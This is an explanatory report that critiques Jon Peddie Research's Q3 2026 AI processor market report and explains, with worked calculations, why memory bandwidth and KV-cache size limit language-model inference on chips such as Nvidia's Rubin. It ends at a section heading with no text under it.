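# Jon Peddie Research's Q3 2026 AI processor report: rack-scale inference, memory limits and consolidation among chip firms

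## What the report found, and how AI inference works

The 203-page *Q3 2026 AI Processors Quarterly Update* is a market report on AI processors, chips built or sold mainly to run neural networks. Jon Peddie Research (2026), a California research and consulting firm known as JPR, released it on 13 October 2026. A single issue costs $2,500 and a four-issue annual subscription costs $4,000, and both include time with the firm's analysts. Only the press release and a table of contents on the firm's shop page are free to read. JPR holds that running AI models has become a job for whole racks of chips, that memory is now the measure that matters, and that consolidation among chip firms has started.

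Jon Peddie, a long-standing analyst of the computer graphics industry, founded the firm in 2001, according to Techra's *Jon Peddie Research*, an entry in an analyst directory. The firm still focuses on graphics, and its figures on graphics cards reach a wide public through the trade press. For example, Tyson's *Latest GPU market analysis shows Nvidia losing ground to AMD* reported the firm's forecast that the graphics card market would shrink slightly each year to 2029. Covering AI processors is a natural extension of this work, since the graphics processor (GPU) became the main chip for AI.

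The firm also sells services to the industry it measures. Jon Peddie Research's *About Us* lists graphics hardware development among the fields it serves, and its staff biographies include one analyst who helps semiconductor start-ups with marketing and fundraising and another who advises graphics and chip companies. Such ties are common among market research firms and do not show bias, but they are relevant when the firm gives a view on which start-ups will last. Jon Peddie Research's *AI Processors Quarterly Update*, the shop page for the series, describes the product as "supply-side", meaning that it tracks what chip makers ship to equipment makers rather than what data centers measure once the equipment is running.

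JPR organized the quarter around four themes. The first is that inference, running a trained model to produce answers, is now a rack-level problem. As evidence, JPR cites new rack systems and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and Google's move to two generations of its own AI chip, the TPU, in one year.

On memory, JPR points to five companies whose products aim to improve memory capacity, memory bandwidth or data movement rather than arithmetic speed. It also cites an AMD chip with 432 gigabytes of fast memory, and investments by AMD, Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave in the same memory-software firm within months of one another.

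The report lists two takeovers, two stock market flotations (one only a filing so far), a large purchase agreement and several funding rounds under the theme of consolidation and capital markets. The last of its four themes is national supply chains, or "AI sovereignty". JPR cites chip programs at Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Xiaomi in China, and others in Europe and Japan. The report covers chips for robots, phones and other devices in a paragraph outside these themes.

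Nearly all of this evidence consists of product announcements and transactions. The release contains no benchmark result, no measurement of how busy the chips are and no memory price. The table of contents adds a clue about where the two technical themes came from. One chapter heading reads "Semidynamics wants to make memory the metric that matters", and another credits Nvidia's new platform with making inference a rack problem. Semidynamics sells memory-focused chip designs and Nvidia sells racks. In the release, what the chapter heading gives as one vendor's ambition has become a finding about the whole industry. The finding may well be right, but it needs support from people who are not selling the remedy. (A practical point for anyone comparing the two documents: the shop page spells Syntiant as "Sentient", Euclyd as "Euclid" and Tranxform as "Transform".)

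### The claims as testable statements

The subtitle of the release is "Inference turns into a system, memory sets the pace, and consolidation begins." Sovereignty has dropped out, and what remains is too loose to check. Stated so that evidence could show them to be false, the claims are roughly these:

1. The output and cost of an inference system depend so much on how its chips, memory, network and power supply work together that a chip's peak arithmetic speed no longer predicts which system does best.
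2. For most inference work, an operator gains more from faster or larger memory than from faster arithmetic.
3. AI processor suppliers are merging or closing at a higher rate than in earlier years, and faster than new ones enter.

The rack claim is wrong if ranking systems by peak chip speed gives the same order as ranking them by measured output. The memory claim is wrong if typical jobs leave the memory idle while the arithmetic units are busy. For the consolidation claim, IEEE Computer Society's *Mapping the $85B AI Processor Landscape*, an article that draws on JPR's data, gives a baseline of three acquisitions a year on average since 2022. Two takeovers in a quarter is a faster pace, but the numbers are far too small to establish a trend. Flotations and funding rounds, which JPR groups with consolidation, tend to work against it because they give companies the money to stay independent.

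None of the claims in the October release was new. The firm had already written that memory bandwidth increasingly constrains AI systems and that the market was entering a phase of consolidation in GraphicSpeak's summary of the previous quarter's edition, *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report*. That summary also called AI "a systems problem", in a sentence the October release repeats almost word for word. In *Jon Peddie Research releases its Q1’26 AI Processors Quarterly Update series report*, Peddie projected that roughly 25 specialized firms would survive to 2030. The October release is therefore better read as an existing view with new examples than as the discovery of a sudden change. Peddie also said in the first-quarter release that the market "has to peak this year", but by October the firm was describing it as still expanding rapidly.

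### Two meanings of "memory sets the pace"

The memory claim as worded above is about speed. A processor that has to wait for data produces fewer answers per second than its arithmetic units would allow. Faster memory, more memory close to the chip, or software that moves less data can reduce the wait. But "memory sets the pace" could also mean that memory makers cannot produce enough for the industry to build as many AI systems as customers want. Fixing that shortage would require more memory factories.

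Delays in getting data to processors and shortages of memory can occur independently. Processors would still spend time waiting for data if memory were cheap and plentiful, and a shortage could leave a company without memory for its servers even if its chips hardly wait at all. Fixing one problem can also worsen the other, because a processor with more fast memory handles large models better but uses more of a scarce product.

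JPR's evidence is about how fast machines run once they are built. It covers capacity per chip, bandwidth, data movement and memory software, and the firm's second-quarter count of suppliers left out memory makers. Memory supply may still limit how many machines the industry can build. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that prices of all memory and storage devices surged in 2026 because of unexpected demand, and they refer to a global shortage of mainstream memory. The limit could instead be electricity. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, noted that Nvidia promotes its latest rack by tokens per megawatt and cost per token, which implies that electricity is the scarce resource.

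### One request, from prompt to answer

People usually describe AI chips by how fast they calculate, but memory limits their speed because of the way a language model produces text.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training sets the weights by running enormous amounts of text through the model and correcting it, which takes weeks on a supercomputer. Afterwards the weights stay fixed. Inference is the computation that runs when somebody uses the model, and it has to happen in seconds. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, argue that the cost of inference now determines whether AI services are economically viable.

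Suppose a lawyer pastes a thirty-page contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. Each is roughly a short word or part of one, and the contract might come to 20,000 tokens.

The model then processes all 20,000 tokens together, in a phase called prefill. The processor fetches a block of weights from memory and applies it to every token of the contract before fetching the next block, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each fetch. The model must also relate the tokens to one another, through a mechanism called attention. This work grows with the square of the length, so a contract twice as long needs about four times as much of it. Prefill therefore tends to be compute-bound, meaning that the speed of calculation sets the limit. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes the phase as ending with the first token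 of the answer and a store of intermediate results called the KV cache.

The letters stand for keys and values. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the closeness of each match determines how much of the corresponding value goes into the result. *SARA* (2026) notes that the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows. The system can therefore save them once and reread them, which takes much less computation than recomputing them for 20,000 tokens with every new word.

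The model then writes the rest of the summary in a phase called decode. It runs the token it has just produced through all its layers to get the next one. For each token, the processor has to load the model's weights again and reread the KV cache for the whole contract, but it does comparatively little arithmetic. It also adds one more key and value per layer to the cache. A 500-token summary takes about 500 such rounds, which must run in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. Engineers call decode memory-bound because the arithmetic units spend much of this time waiting for data from memory. A chip that calculated twice as fast would therefore finish the summary only slightly sooner.

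The lawyer notices a pause before the first word, which is mainly prefill, plus any time in a queue. Decode then determines how fast the words appear.

Operators ease the problem by batching, which means decoding for many users at once so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Batching helps much less with the KV cache, because each conversation needs its own. According to *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026), the cache grows in direct proportion to the number of requests in the batch, their length and the number of layers in the model. Long documents and many simultaneous users therefore take up more memory and increase the amount of data the processor has to keep rereading.

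AI agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, push this further. Each step sends the model the whole history of the task plus a little new material. *DualPath* (2026) describes an agent session with a prompt of 30,300 tokens. The system had already processed 99% of them and kept the results in its KV cache, so only about 300 tokens needed prefill. It also had to find the old cache, which is often stored elsewhere in the data center, and bring it back to the processor. This session may not be typical, but it shows why Nvidia, AMD and CoreWeave would all invest in software that manages KV caches.

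Reasoning models also add to the load because they write a long chain of intermediate "thoughts" before they answer, and every token in that chain goes through decode and into the cache.

JPR's argument about memory is most plausible for chatbots and agents with long histories and long answers, which make up a large part of current demand. It is weaker for some other kinds of inference. Prefill is also part of inference, and a service that reads long documents and returns one-word verdicts may hardly be memory-bound. Ma and Patterson judge that diffusion models, which draft all the tokens in one step and then refine them, need more computation but not more memory. Even decode has bottlenecks besides memory bandwidth. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management, lists memory capacity, scheduling overhead and network delay among the usual ones.

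### DRAM, HBM and SRAM

Inference depends on two properties of memory that product announcements often fail to distinguish. The model and its caches must fit within the memory's capacity, which is the amount of data it can hold. Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second, and it limits how quickly the processor can go through the model and caches during decode.

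DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, on chips separate from the processor. It is comparatively cheap and servers have a lot of it, but its connection to the processor is narrow. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of the same kind of memory chips stacked right beside the processor, with a far wider connection. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, one stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, holds 48 gigabytes and delivers about 1,638 gigabytes per second, while an ordinary DRAM module holds 64 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes per second. The stack has about 32 times the bandwidth, three-quarters of the capacity and roughly ten times the bandwidth per watt.

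HBM cost 35% more per gigabyte in 2025 than in 2023 because taller stacks are harder to manufacture, while the cost of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM fell by nearly half between 2022 and 2025. Both costs surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect them to diverge again in the long run.

SRAM sits on the processor die and is the fastest of the three, but has by far the least capacity. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq once tried to avoid external memory by filling very large chips with SRAM, but language models outgrew it. Ma and Patterson report that both firms later had to add DRAM, and conclude that SRAM alone is not enough. Nvidia has nevertheless adopted Groq's design, and TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes the resulting chip as dominated by SRAM, with no HBM. This is consistent with Ma and Patterson's conclusion, because Nvidia's chip does not have to hold everything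 on its own. It is part of a platform whose GPUs carry eight HBM stacks each.

Ordinary DRAM has also become more important, so buyers need to consider it as well as HBM. TechInsights' *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) calls it a primary design constraint for inference servers, now that inputs can run to millions of tokens and a server may have thousands of sessions open.

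The 432 gigabytes on AMD's chip, JPR's main example, is a measure of memory capacity, not bandwidth. A buyer can use it to work out how large a model, and how many conversations, will fit beside one processor. To estimate how fast the processor will write its answers, the buyer would also need the chip's bandwidth, which the release doesn't give.

Processors' arithmetic speed has long grown faster than their memory bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Those figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, the format of scientific computing. AI inference uses much shorter number formats, so the exact ratio does not apply to it, but arithmetic speed has still grown faster than bandwidth.

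### Why the work fills a rack

A rack is a tall metal cabinet that holds servers in a data center. In a rack-scale system, one vendor designs the cabinet's processors, memory, network switches, power supply and cooling together and sells them as a single computer.

Before large language models, inference in a data center usually ran on one chip. The weights of a leading model no longer fit on one chip, so operators have to spread them over many. Mixture-of-experts models need even more memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 parallel sub-networks, called experts, in each mixture-of-experts layer. Each token passes through only a few of them, but all must be in memory because the next token may use different ones. The chips must also exchange partial results at every step of decode, so the network between them affects the speed of every answer. These messages are small and very frequent, and Ma and Patterson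 point out that network delay therefore matters more than bandwidth. JPR presents racks and memory as separate themes, but operators need racks in large part because the models are too big for one chip's memory.

Prefill and decode also interfere with each other. If both run on the same GPU, one long contract can delay the answers that other users are already receiving. Many operators therefore run the two phases on different machines, an arrangement known as disaggregation, which *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calls the standard approach for large-scale services. In the lawyer's case, one group of processors would read the contract and send the finished KV cache to another group, which would write the summary. For a request of about 32,000 tokens, a single copy of the model MiniMax-M2.5 produces cache data at roughly 60 gigabits per second, well beyond what a typical machine can send to another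 data center over Ethernet. The two groups therefore need a fast network between them, so in practice they are usually placed close together.

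## How to read the supplier counts and the $588 billion market figure

Jon Peddie Research (JPR) tracks 154 suppliers and 295 products, and it values the market those suppliers are pursuing at $588 billion. The counts are a reasonable guide to how many companies are trying to sell AI processors, but a poor measure of growth because JPR has widened its coverage over time. JPR has not publicly stated what period the $588 billion covers.

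The table below compares the October figures with JPR's others. Peddie (2025) counted 115 companies in July 2025 in *Jon Peddie Research publishes Q2’25 AI Processors Market Development report*. Peddie's next edition, *Jon Peddie Research releases its Q3’25 AI Processors Quarterly Update series report*, gives 137. The fourth-quarter figures come from a shop page, Jon Peddie Research's *AI Processors Quarterly Update Report*. The last row comes from *There are 11 types of AI processors* (Peddie, 2026), which draws on the tracker, a product database that the firm sells separately.

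| Edition or article | Companies | Products | Market value | Start-up investment to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 115 | not given | not given | $13.5 billion since 2006 |
| Q3 2025 | 137 | not given | $387 billion | $13.5 billion since 2006 |
| Q4 2025 | 146 | not given | $494 billion | not given |
| Q1 2026 | 135 | not given | $493 billion | $28.8 billion since 2000 |
| Q2 2026 | 151 | more than 290 | not given | not given |
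| Q3 2026 | 154 | 295 | $588 billion | not given |
| Tracker article, 4 December 2026 | 162 | 399 | not given | over $42 billion |

Neither Jon Peddie Research's wire release for the second-quarter edition nor GraphicSpeak's summary includes a market value, so the rise from $493 billion to $588 billion spans two quarters.

### What JPR counts as a supplier

In the first quarter of 2026, Peddie defined the suppliers as companies "actively manufacturing or planning to manufacture AI processors". A start-up with a design but no chip therefore counts the same as Nvidia. JPR also includes companies that only license designs to chip makers. It excludes memory makers, even SK Hynix. Demand for HBM helped make SK Hynix the third-largest chip seller of 2025 in a ranking by the research firm Gartner (2026).

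JPR appears to have changed how it treats ordinary processors (CPUs). In his IEEE Computer Society column, Peddie excluded them from market totals because they do so many other jobs, but JPR's October 2026 release lists x86 and Arm CPUs among its ten processor families. Peddie explains that the tracker at first included only products with a GPU or a neural processing unit (NPU), JPR's term for any processor built for matrix arithmetic. Makers of other designs objected, and JPR added those designs. It now counts an Arm processor as an AI processor if the manufacturer presents it as one, though Peddie says the firm filters out marketing where it can.

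It is unclear when the change happened, since Peddie already listed CPUs among the product types in the third quarter of 2025. It is also unclear whether JPR now includes CPU sales in the dollar total. Including them would affect the $588 billion figure far more than a few extra companies affect the supplier count.

Part of the growth in the series comes from JPR adding existing companies to its list. The number of public companies rose from 19 in the July 2025 edition to 35 in the next. Those 16 extra companies cannot all have been start-ups going public, because Peddie and a co-author counted only 17 filings by start-ups to go public in the whole period since 2020, in Electronic Design's *Is It Make-or-Break Time for AI Processor Startups?* The same caution applies to the 267% growth in the number of suppliers since 2012 that Peddie (2026) reported in *Too many AI chips, too few customers*.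 If the count ends near 154, it began at about 42, and the growth rate includes every change in coverage since.

The fall from 146 companies to 135 may also reflect a change in bookkeeping. In January 2026, Jon Peddie Research (2026) reported that the market had attracted 120 start-ups and that other firms had acquired 21 companies. Subtracting 21 from 120 gives 99, the number of start-ups in the first-quarter edition. JPR may have removed acquired firms from its list that winter, in which case the drop would not show that eleven suppliers disappeared in three months.

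The tracker article lists only eight more companies than the October release but 104 more products, and it came out less than eight weeks later. The industry did not launch a hundred processors in that time, so the tracker almost certainly counts more finely or more widely than the quarterly report. It also has an eleventh category, for firms that only license designs. Adding the December figures to the quarterly series would therefore show a false 35% jump in products. The 162 companies are only those still operating. Peddie counts 191 that have entered the market since 2010, his somewhat arbitrary starting point.

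### How the product count works

*AMD, Intel, Nvidia expand AI portfolios* (Peddie, 3 December 2026) explains how the tracker counts products. Each database row counts as one product, whether it covers a single chip, a family of chips, a complete system or something buyers can no longer order.

JPR's total includes overlapping rows. AMD's MI350 family and the MI355X, which belongs to that family, have separate rows. Nvidia's A100 appears twice under slightly different names.

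Company totals also depend on judgment. The database has 20 rows for Intel, but Peddie removed one that was for a Kalray chip and added two missing Intel products, for a total of 21. Nvidia has 36 rows, or 41 if Groq's are included. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired part of its team. Peddie groups the two companies in one comparison and separates them in another.

The other 159 active companies have 313 rows, a mean of 1.97 each, but the rows are spread very unevenly. Four companies have none and 95 have one, so the median is one. The remaining 60 hold 218 rows, or about 3.6 each. AMD has 22 rows, about 11 times the mean of 1.97.

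Adding the adjusted totals for AMD, Intel and Nvidia to the 313 gives 397 rows. Peddie's article the next day gives a total of 399 products, so both counts evidently come from nearly the same data.

The count doesn't show how many of these products are on sale, which a buyer would rather know. When Peddie asked AMD which of its chips had reached end of life, AMD described which products were replacing which but gave no dates for last orders or the end of manufacturing.

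### What the $588 billion could refer to

The $588 billion figure cannot be one quarter's sales. Nvidia, the largest supplier, reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, less than a fifth of that amount.

An annual forecast is more likely. In Electronic Design, Peddie and his co-author cited estimates that the market would top $494 billion in 2026. JPR gave the same figure with its fourth-quarter 2025 edition, which suggests that it was a forecast for the year ahead. The $588 billion could be an updated forecast for 2026 or a new one for 2027.

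Peddie also gives a much smaller figure in an undated IEEE Computer Society column, which values the market at $85 billion "today" and counts 138 companies. The count suggests he wrote it in the second half of 2025, when JPR's quarterly edition listed 137 companies and a market of $387 billion. The Electronic Design article gives both $85 billion and $494 billion without reconciling them. Leaving CPUs out of the smaller figure might explain part of the gap.

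Even so, $85 billion is too low for 2025. Gartner put that year's sales of AI processors at more than $200 billion, with HBM as a separate item, and Nvidia's chip revenue alone at $125.7 billion. Omdia (2025), another research firm, had forecast $207 billion for data center GPUs and AI accelerators in 2025, after $123 billion in 2024. (Omdia also expected only $286 billion by 2030, a forecast that Nvidia's growth has already overtaken.)

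JPR's $387 billion is nearly twice what Gartner and Omdia found for 2025. AI PC processors explain little of the gap, since TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts their revenue at $19.6 billion for the year. But if the $387 billion was a forecast for a later year, comparing it with 2025 figures is unfair.

For 2026, Nvidia's accounts are the firmest starting point. Its data center revenue was $75.2 billion in the first quarter of its fiscal year, according to Fortune (2026), and Nvidia reported $89.0 billion for the second. The October quarter brought the nine-month total to $271.8 billion. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026), an analysis on JPR's site, reports that the company forecasts total revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter. If data centers again account for 93% of that, Nvidia's data center revenue for the fiscal year, which runs about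 a month behind the calendar year, will be roughly $393 billion.

That sum includes whole racks as well as processors, which makes it much larger than processor revenue alone. Gartner credited Nvidia with $125.7 billion in chip revenue for all of 2025, while Nvidia's own figures imply total revenue of about $104 billion in just the six months to October 2025. Gartner probably left out much of what Nvidia sells as systems and network equipment.

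Industry forecasts for 2026 vary with what they include. In April, Gartner (2026) expected AI chips, including HBM and networking parts as well as processors, to make up about 30% of a $1,320 billion chip market, or some $396 billion. In August, Gartner (2026) raised its forecast for the whole market to $1,555 billion and attributed 36.5% of it, or about $568 billion, to the "AI data center ecosystem". IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (2026) uses a narrower category, putting CPUs, GPUs, other accelerators and network chips for data centers at $281 billion.

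| Source | Period | What the figure covers | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 2025 | AI processors, without HBM | over 200 |
| Omdia | 2025, forecast | Data center GPUs and AI accelerators | 207 |
| IDC | 2026, forecast in April | Data center CPUs, GPUs, other accelerators and network chips | 281 |
| Nvidia | Fiscal year to January 2027, partly forecast | One company's data center chips, systems and networking | about 393 |
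| Gartner | 2026, forecast in April | AI chips, including HBM and networking | about 396 |
| Gartner | 2026, forecast in August | Chips for the "AI data center ecosystem" | about 568 |
| Jon Peddie Research | Not stated | The market AI processor suppliers are pursuing | 588 |
| Gartner | 2026, forecast in August | All chips except memory | 718 |

Gartner's $568 billion is probably close to JPR's $588 billion only by coincidence, so it does little to support JPR's figure. Between April and August, Gartner raised its forecast for the whole chip market by $235 billion, and $204 billion of that was memory. JPR leaves out memory makers.

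The $588 billion also can't plausibly be sales of AI processors alone in 2026. That would be 82% of Gartner's forecast for all non-memory chips, leaving $130 billion for every other kind, but IDC expects $406 billion of non-memory chips to go to uses outside data centers.

The $588 billion figure is credible if Jon Peddie Research (JPR) counts broadly. The total could include Nvidia's racks at full price, as well as phone, PC and embedded chips at full price, even though AI is only one of their uses. JPR describes the series as covering integrated, embedded and discrete chips. IDC forecasts $89.8 billion for chips in mobile devices and $136.6 billion for chips in other connected devices, so the choice of which chips to count can change the total by $100 billion or more. The public evidence best fits an annual forecast with a wide scope, though only JPR can confirm this.

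Market shares calculated from such totals are unreliable. Nvidia's $393 billion in revenue is 67% of JPR's figure and 99% of Gartner's April figure, but neither percentage is a true share because that revenue includes systems.

Adding figures from different points in the supply chain is also a mistake. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reported $87.4 billion in sales of GPU servers for the second quarter of 2026. Many of those servers contain processors that Nvidia had already booked as revenue, so adding Nvidia's revenue to the server sales would count the same chips twice.

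Most of the market is out of reach for start-ups. Peddie puts GPU suppliers' share at 94%, in both dollars and units. If that share applies to the October figure of $588 billion, about $35 billion remains for other companies, possibly including Google, because JPR classes its TPU as an NPU.

### What the investment totals can tell an investor

JPR's totals for investment in AI processor start-ups are also hard to compare. In the third quarter of 2025, Peddie reported $13.5 billion since 2006, the same amount as in the previous edition. By January 2026 the total was over $28.5 billion, and the first-quarter edition put it at $28.8 billion since 2000. In September Peddie cited more than $31 billion in a passage about the years since 2012. The figure in the December article is over $42 billion.

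The earlier start date can hardly explain why the total doubled, since Jon Peddie Research (JPR) dates the AI processor era from 2010. A wider definition of investment is more likely, because JPR referred in January to "private and corporate investment", while its 2025 releases had not mentioned corporate money.

The total rose by about $11 billion in the ten weeks before 4 December, after rising by little more than $2 billion between the first-quarter edition and September. Some of the $11 billion may be new money, but Peddie's article does not list the deals behind it, so subtracting one total from another does not give a reliable rate of investment.

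The totals are also a poor guide to a typical company's finances. Peddie and his co-author noted in Electronic Design that six companies had each raised more than $1 billion, so those six had received over a fifth of the $28 billion invested by then. Because the totals are cumulative, they include money spent years ago and don't show how much the companies have left.

### A procedure for using a market figure

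1. Copy the figure with its exact wording, publication date and period. If the source gives no period, as with the $588 billion, do not label it annual sales.
2. List what the figure includes: CPUs, memory, networking, complete systems, and chips for phones and PCs. Mark anything the source leaves unclear.
3. Calculate growth only between editions with the same definition. In JPR's series, treat a change of ten or so suppliers as noise, and keep the tracker's counts separate from the quarterly ones.
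4. Compare the figure with the reported revenue of the largest supplier and with a forecast for all non-memory chips. A total for AI processors should normally fall between the two, after an allowance for any systems in the supplier's revenue.
5. To judge one company's prospects, subtract the sales it cannot compete for. For a start-up without a GPU, that is most of the market.
6. If half the figure would change the decision, ask the publisher for its definitions before relying on it. JPR's analysts could say which year the $588 billion refers to, whether it includes CPUs, and whether it values a rack as a whole or only the processors inside.

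## How to calculate whether memory limits an inference job

Anyone with a chip's data sheet and a model's published dimensions can estimate whether memory limits the speed of a job. The estimate depends on how many bytes the chip must read, how many operations it must perform, and how fast it can do each.

### The roofline rule

A processor can read data and calculate at the same time, so the slower activity determines how long a step takes. Engineers call this the roofline model:

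*Step time = bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth, or operations ÷ arithmetic speed, whichever is longer.*

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a job performs for each byte it reads. A chip's machine balance, or ridge point, is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory limits any job whose intensity is below the chip's balance, and arithmetic limits any job above it. In an example from *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), an ordinary processor performs a trillion operations per second and reads 50 gigabytes per second. Its balance is 20 operations per byte, so a job that performs fewer leaves the arithmetic units partly idle.

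### One user

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google DeepMind, has 30.7 billion weights, according to its model card. The model is dense, meaning every token uses all of them. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the chip has to read 30.7 gigabytes for each decode step.

Ma and Patterson put the top speed of an HBM4 stack at 2,048 gigabytes per second (the 1,638 in their rougher comparison is for a slower grade). Eight stacks would deliver 16.4 terabytes per second, enough for about 530 steps per second. The Rubin GPU, which Nvidia now ships in its NVL72 rack, also has eight stacks, but Nvidia lists it at 288 gigabytes and 19.2 terabytes per second. At that speed, reading the weights once takes 1.6 milliseconds, so the GPU can run at most 625 steps per second. An earlier specification table, which Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reproduced,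 listed 22 terabytes per second with the same 8-bit arithmetic speed. A buyer still using that table would overestimate decode speed by about 15%.

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 61.4 billion operations. Rubin performs 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic takes 3.5 microseconds. Reading the weights takes about 456 times as long. The job's intensity is 2 operations per byte, far below the chip's balance of 911. Doubling the chip's bandwidth would therefore nearly double the speed of the answer, but this user would notice no difference if only its arithmetic speed doubled.

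The calculation must use the chip's arithmetic speed for the job's number format. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, 50 quadrillion operations per second, is for 4-bit numbers and a "sparse" model, in which the chip can skip some of the weights. The figure for an ordinary dense model in the same format is 35 quadrillion.

### Sharing the weights among users

Batching, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares to one warehouse trip that fills many orders, keeps the reading time for the weights at 1.6 milliseconds however many users share it. Each extra user adds 3.5 microseconds of arithmetic, so the two are equal at about 456 users. As a formula:

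*Break-even batch = machine balance × bytes per weight ÷ 2.*

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts the break-even point for Nvidia's older H100 with 16-bit weights at about 295 users. The break-even point also depends on software, because some systems store weights in 8 bits but convert them to 16 bits before calculating. Rubin's 16-bit speed is only 4 quadrillion operations per second, so such a system running on Rubin would break even at about 104 users.

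Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches to reach break-even. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has 552 billion weights in its main network but uses only 16 billion of them per token during decode. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the chips read almost all the weights, but each user requires only about a thirty-fifth of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need. This raises break-even roughly 35-fold, to about 16,000 users across all the chips that hold the model.

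These figures cover only the weights, not the users' KV caches.

### The size of the KV cache

Attention in each layer runs in several parallel units called heads, and each stored key or value is a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension. The cache for one conversation is therefore:

*Cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.*

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers it needs 327,680 bytes per token, and Singh calculates 42 gigabytes for a 128,000-token conversation.

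Gemma 4 31B needs the formula twice because it has two kinds of layer. According to Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, 50 of its 60 layers look back over only the last 1,024 tokens and have 16 key-value heads, while the other 10 look at the whole conversation and have 4. The head dimensions are 256 and 512, as Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, reports. With a 16-bit cache:

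- The 50 local layers need 2 × 50 × 16 × 256 × 2 × 1,024 bytes, or 0.84 gigabytes, however long the conversation gets.
- The 10 global layers need 2 × 10 × 4 × 512 × 2 bytes, or 81,920 bytes, for every token.

A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 1.66 gigabytes, and one of 100,000 tokens takes 9.03. Multiplying all 60 layers by the full 100,000 tokens would give 90 gigabytes, about ten times too much, so it helps to check a model's layer types before using the formula. Bainsla measured 3.53 gigabytes for a request of about 32,000 tokens on a real system, close to the 3.52 the formula gives.

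### How many users fit, and how fast they go

A Rubin GPU has 257 gigabytes of memory left after loading the weights. Dividing that by the cache per user gives the largest batch that fits, and the batch's speed can be calculated from the total bytes the GPU reads from memory.

| Users and context | Cache format | Read per step | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
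|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 10,000 tokens | 16-bit | 32 GB | 1.7 ms | under 0.01 ms | 593 | 593 |
| 155 users, 10,000 tokens | 16-bit | 288 GB | 15.0 ms | 0.9 ms | 67 | 10,300 |
| 310 users, 10,000 tokens | 8-bit | 288 GB | 15.0 ms | 1.7 ms | 67 | 20,700 |
| 1 user, 100,000 tokens | 16-bit | 40 GB | 2.1 ms | 0.02 ms | 483 | 483 |
| 28 users, 100,000 tokens | 16-bit | 284 GB | 14.8 ms | 0.6 ms | 68 | 1,900 |
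| 56 users, 100,000 tokens | 8-bit | 284 GB | 14.8 ms | 1.1 ms | 68 | 3,800 |

The arithmetic column includes attention, calculated at the chip's slower 16-bit speed. Even so, reading from memory takes at least eight times as long as the arithmetic in every row. The memory fills up well before the batch reaches 456 users, and by the time it is full, most of the memory traffic is cache. At 10,000 tokens each, the caches of 19 users are together larger than the model.

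For almost any real conversation with Gemma, no batch size would make the whole decode step compute-bound, even if every user's cache fit in memory. Each user adds 3.5 microseconds of arithmetic on the weights, and Rubin can read 67 megabytes in that time. A user whose cache is larger than that adds more reading time than arithmetic time. Gemma's cache passes that size after about 75 tokens.

By the same calculation, a chip with Rubin's bandwidth but 432 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of the AMD chip that JPR cites, would hold 242 users at 10,000 tokens each instead of 155. But each step would take 22 milliseconds, so every user would get a slower answer, and total output would rise by only about 4%. Extra capacity helps more when the model barely fits, or when the operator wants to keep idle conversations ready. JPR's release treats capacity and bandwidth together, but the output of a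 busy decode service of this kind depends almost entirely on bandwidth.

Real systems fall somewhat short of these numbers. Bainsla ran Gemma on an Nvidia A100, an older GPU, with 15 gibibytes set aside for caches. Simple division gives room for four requests of 32,000 tokens, but the software could run only three without interruption because it reserves extra memory while it processes a new prompt.

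Speed also falls short of the calculated limit. With those three requests and 16-bit weights, each step had to read about 62 gigabytes of weights and 10.6 gigabytes of cache. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so the minimum is roughly 36 milliseconds per step. In an exploratory run, the step took 51 milliseconds. The weight calculations took 37 milliseconds against a minimum of 30, and attention took 11 against a minimum of 5. A planner could reasonably add 40% to a calculated step time until a test on the actual system gives a better figure.

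Published speeds need checking against the same formula. Singh gives a long-context ceiling of 10.2 million tokens per second for Llama-3-70B on an H100, but this is the rate at which the chip can reread tokens already in the cache. Generating one new token in a 128,000-token conversation requires rereading all 128,000, so the chip can output at most about 80 tokens per second.

### Whether arithmetic is still pulling ahead of bandwidth

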